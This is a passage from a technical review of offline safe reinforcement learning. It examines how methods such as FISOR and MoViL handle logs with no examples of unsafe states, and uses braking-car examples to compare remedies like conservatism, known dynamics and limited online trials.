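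The braking log is an example. It could come from a car that can decelerate at up to 5 m/s² or from one that can't exceed 2 m/s², because drivers who press the pedal lightly produce the same log in both. A policy that starts braking as hard as it can at 20 metres from the wall stops the stronger car after 10 metres, but the weaker car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The 25-metre limit is longer than the stronger car needs, but no smaller limit is safe for both.

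Only an assumption or a fact from outside the log, such as a brake specification, can rule out one of the environments. Without such information, guaranteeing zero violations requires the policy to avoid everything the log doesn't show to be safe. Sometimes this is impossible because every available action leads to a state the log doesn't cover.

### What the coverage conditions require

The papers on FISOR and MoViL both state a condition on the data. Zheng and colleagues write theirs as a ratio:

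0 ≤ d^π(s) / d^D(s) ≤ C

Here d^π(s) is how often the learned policy visits state s, d^D(s) is how often s appears in the dataset, and C is a finite constant. With C = 10, a state in which the policy spends 1% of its time must make up at least 0.1% of the data. If the policy visits a state that is not in the dataset, the ratio is infinite.

FISOR restricts the policy's actions in the logged states, and the bounded ratio extends this restriction to the states that the policy visits. However, FISOR's weights compare actions within a state and do not keep the ratio bounded, and a developer cannot measure d^π without running the policy or having a model. Zheng and colleagues call strict enforcement a long-standing challenge for offline learning. They mention constraining V_h^π, the policy's own risk, as an alternative, but that would tie the safety estimate to the policy again and make training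 less stable.

The condition on the ratio can hold even if the log never shows where safety ends. A policy that drives exactly like the careful drivers in a crash-free log satisfies it with C = 1 and stays safe. The condition fails when reward weighting or imitation errors take the policy beyond what the log covers.

MoViL's theorem instead needs a minimum probability α that the behaviour policy stays in a safe set C. The careful drivers meet this condition easily, with α equal to 1 if C is the set of states they visit. The theorem still doesn't apply to their log because it also limits how far the estimated probability may exceed the true one, and in Wang and Zhang's setting that limit is less than 0.1. At an unvisited state where a crash is unavoidable, the true probability of a safe continuation is 0. A network trained only on the label 1 outputs something close to 1 there, so the error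 is about ten times the limit. The theorem therefore does depend on evidence from the unsafe side, through its error bound rather than through α.

### Experiments with less data

Zheng and colleagues retrained FISOR and the stronger baselines on half of the data and on a tenth of it. With a tenth, all the baselines failed badly. FISOR became slightly less safe but still met the cost limits, which the researchers attribute to training its parts separately.

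Wang and Zhang trained MoViL's set and action networks on between 25% and 100% of the data in three tasks. Reward and cost stayed fairly stable, and 25% of the data gave results comparable to the full set. But they kept the imitation policy and the cost critic unchanged, so the proposed actions still came from a policy trained on the full selection of good trajectories, and the fallback still used a critic trained on all the logged violations. The test therefore shows that the safety check needs less data than the log contains, but leaves open whether MoViL as a whole does.

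Neither experiment tests what happens when the data never crosses the boundary, because a smaller sample of the same log normally contains the same kinds of events. If 100 trajectories in a log cross the boundary and the experimenter keeps each trajectory with a probability of 10%, about ten crossings remain, and the chance of losing them all is 0.9^100, or roughly one in 38,000. Subsampling therefore makes the estimate of the boundary noisier everywhere, but it doesn't reproduce the logs of careful operators, which have no data on one side of the boundary.

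A few experiments vary the kind of data. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) divides part of the log into desirable trajectories, which are safe and earn high rewards, and undesirable ones, and trains a policy to favour the former. With only desirable trajectories, it learned policies with high rewards and relatively low costs. With only undesirable ones, rewards were usually very low, and costs were very high in some tasks, such as AntCircle. The method teaches a policy which whole trajectories to favour and does not estimate a feasible region, so the result is mainly evidence that good examples help an imitator more than bad ones.

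Yu and colleagues tested the question more directly. In a simulated bicycle model, they held the number of labelled states fixed and varied the number of unlabelled states, which come from the last steps before collisions. Adding even a few unlabelled states quickly improved learning. Their explanation is that states labelled as safe often come from cautious controllers that stay well away from the true boundary, while the unlabelled steps include aggressive actions that may cross it. The labelled set still included collisions, so the learner always had some evidence of failure.

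Tabbara and Sibai left a band around the obstacle out of their training data, but they did not intend this as a test of missing states and report no comparison with the band included. The data had labels on both sides of the band, so the learned barrier only had to cross zero somewhere in between. A log without violations is harder to learn from because it has no labels on the unsafe side.

The Dubins car would suit a test because a grid computation already gives its true feasible region. An experimenter could delete every transition with sharp steering near the obstacle from one copy of the log, delete the same number of transitions at random from a second copy, and train each method on both. The experimenter would then measure the share of infeasible states each method accepts, which is the dangerous error, and the share of feasible states it rejects, which restricts the policy unnecessarily.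 Training on a third copy without collisions would show whether FISOR and MoViL then classify nearly every state as feasible.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption it adds | Likely result if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat unseen states as unsafe | the method recognises unfamiliar states and always has a familiar way out | lost reward, or no permitted action |
| Smoothness | a limit on how fast the safety value changes outside the data | infeasible states pass |
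| Known dynamics | the model is right at unseen speeds and forces | a boundary in the wrong place |
| Intervention labels | supervisors step in because of danger, and in time | excess caution or missed danger |
| Constraint inference | operators know the limits and want the reward | habits that look like limits |
| Synthetic unsafe data | invented failures match real ones | a boundary in the wrong place |
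| Limited online correction | a trial can begin with enough margin | a violation during the trial |

Treating unseen states as unsafe is the natural response to the two-environment argument, since it prepares for environment B. The usual objection is that it reduces performance. Zheng and colleagues argue that CPQ distorts its value function by assigning high costs to unfamiliar actions. Tayal and colleagues say that penalties on unfamiliar states lead to barriers that substantially underestimate the safe region, but their measurements only partly support this. In their obstacle task, the safe set had a volume of 92.6% with V-OCBF, only slightly more than the 90.9% with Tabbara and Sibai's conservative barrier. The volume was 83.3% with the in-distribution barrier, which labels the results of rare actions as unsafe.

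Smoothness lets a learner extend safe labels to nearby states, but only if the bound on the slope also holds where there is no data. At speeds up to 10 m/s, the braking car's barrier, B = d − v²/10, never changes by more than about 2.24 per unit of distance or speed. At 35 metres and 10 m/s, B is 25. If the same bound held up to 20 m/s, B could fall by at most 22.4 between those speeds, so 35 metres would count as safe at 20 m/s with 2.6 metres to spare. But B is actually −5 at 20 m/s, and the car hits the wall at 7 m/s. The proofs for barriers learned from demonstrations avoid this step because, as Tabbara and Sibai point out, they assume that the data cover the whole region where the system will operate.

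Known dynamics would correct both braking errors if the engineer knew the maximum deceleration, b. Knowing only that stopping distance is v²/(2b) corrects the error at 20 m/s, because b can be calculated from a single stop under full braking at any speed. The formula does not help with the drivers who never braked hard, because b cannot be determined from their log. A model learned from the same log also lacks this information, which may be why Tayal and colleagues got worse results when they trained the barrier through a learned model.

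Intervention labels can mark feasible states as unsafe. Suppose a supervisor takes over at 14 metres and 10 m/s, brakes fully and stops 4 metres short. Labelling that state unsafe moves the boundary from 10 metres to at least 14, although the recorded stop proves that the state was feasible. Labelling the controller's proposal unsafe is also wrong if the proposal was to coast for one more step, since the car could still have stopped from 13 metres. The takeover adds the supervisor's opinion that the situation was getting worse. A learner could use that opinion to raise the estimated risk of continuing as before, but the opinion shouldn't override the outcome of the stop. Takeovers for comfort or convenience would have to be left out.

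Constraint inference from demonstrations is an attempt to learn the rules operators follow from the rewards they pass up. Tabbara and Sibai cite several such methods. Suppose that drivers want short trips, that an unconstrained driver would brake later than 12 metres in 30% of trips, and that none of 100 recorded drivers does. The probability of this by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so something is stopping them. If the unconstrained figure were 1%, it would happen by chance 37% of the time, and the log would provide almost no evidence of a constraint. Even strong evidence that something is stopping the drivers doesn't show what it is. They may know that the brakes are weak, or they may simply dislike braking hard.

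The inferred limit would also be a limit on feasibility, not on h, because skilled drivers avoid both the wall and every state from which they would hit it. *Your Learned Constraint Is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, a 2025 paper by Qadri and colleagues on Tabbara and Sibai's list, makes the same point in its title. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system ends up in failure. A learner could then skip the whole recursion for V_h, but the limit is only valid for vehicles with similar brakes.

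Synthetic unsafe data can come from a simulator, from random actions or from a rule that labels the edge of the data as unsafe, which is another way of treating unseen states as unsafe. Simulated crashes reproduce the simulator's errors. If the simulator assumes a dry road and 5 m/s² of braking, a car approaching a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop. On a wet road with 3 m/s², a car that starts braking at 12 metres hits the wall at 5.3 m/s. Random actions produce real failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* used a million transitions from random actions, half its offline data, to make the recorded failures more varied, but it did so in simulation, where a crash damages nothing.

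Zheng and colleagues suggest extending FISOR with online interaction. According to Tabbara and Sibai, developers of learned safety filters often assume they can also interact online, by running the filter, labeling the new states as safe or unsafe, retraining and repeating. This can be dangerous while the filter is still poor.

An engineer can find out which of the two cars they have by driving at 10 m/s and braking fully 30 metres from the wall. The strong brakes stop the car in 10 metres and the weak ones in 25, so the trial is safe with either car, and the engineer can tell them apart almost immediately from the deceleration. The remaining risk is that hard braking might work worse than light braking. If the wheels locked and the deceleration fell to 1.5 m/s², the car would need 33 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

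The same approach works for higher speeds. If the engineer raises the speed by 1 m/s at a time and redraws the line through the two latest measurements, each prediction is at most 0.6 metres too short. A one-metre margin is therefore enough for every step up to 20 m/s, whereas the single jump from 10 m/s was wrong by 15 metres. This works only if stopping distance changes gradually. It does not protect against a patch of ice or a bridge that collapses above a certain load, because the first measurement past the limit would be an accident.
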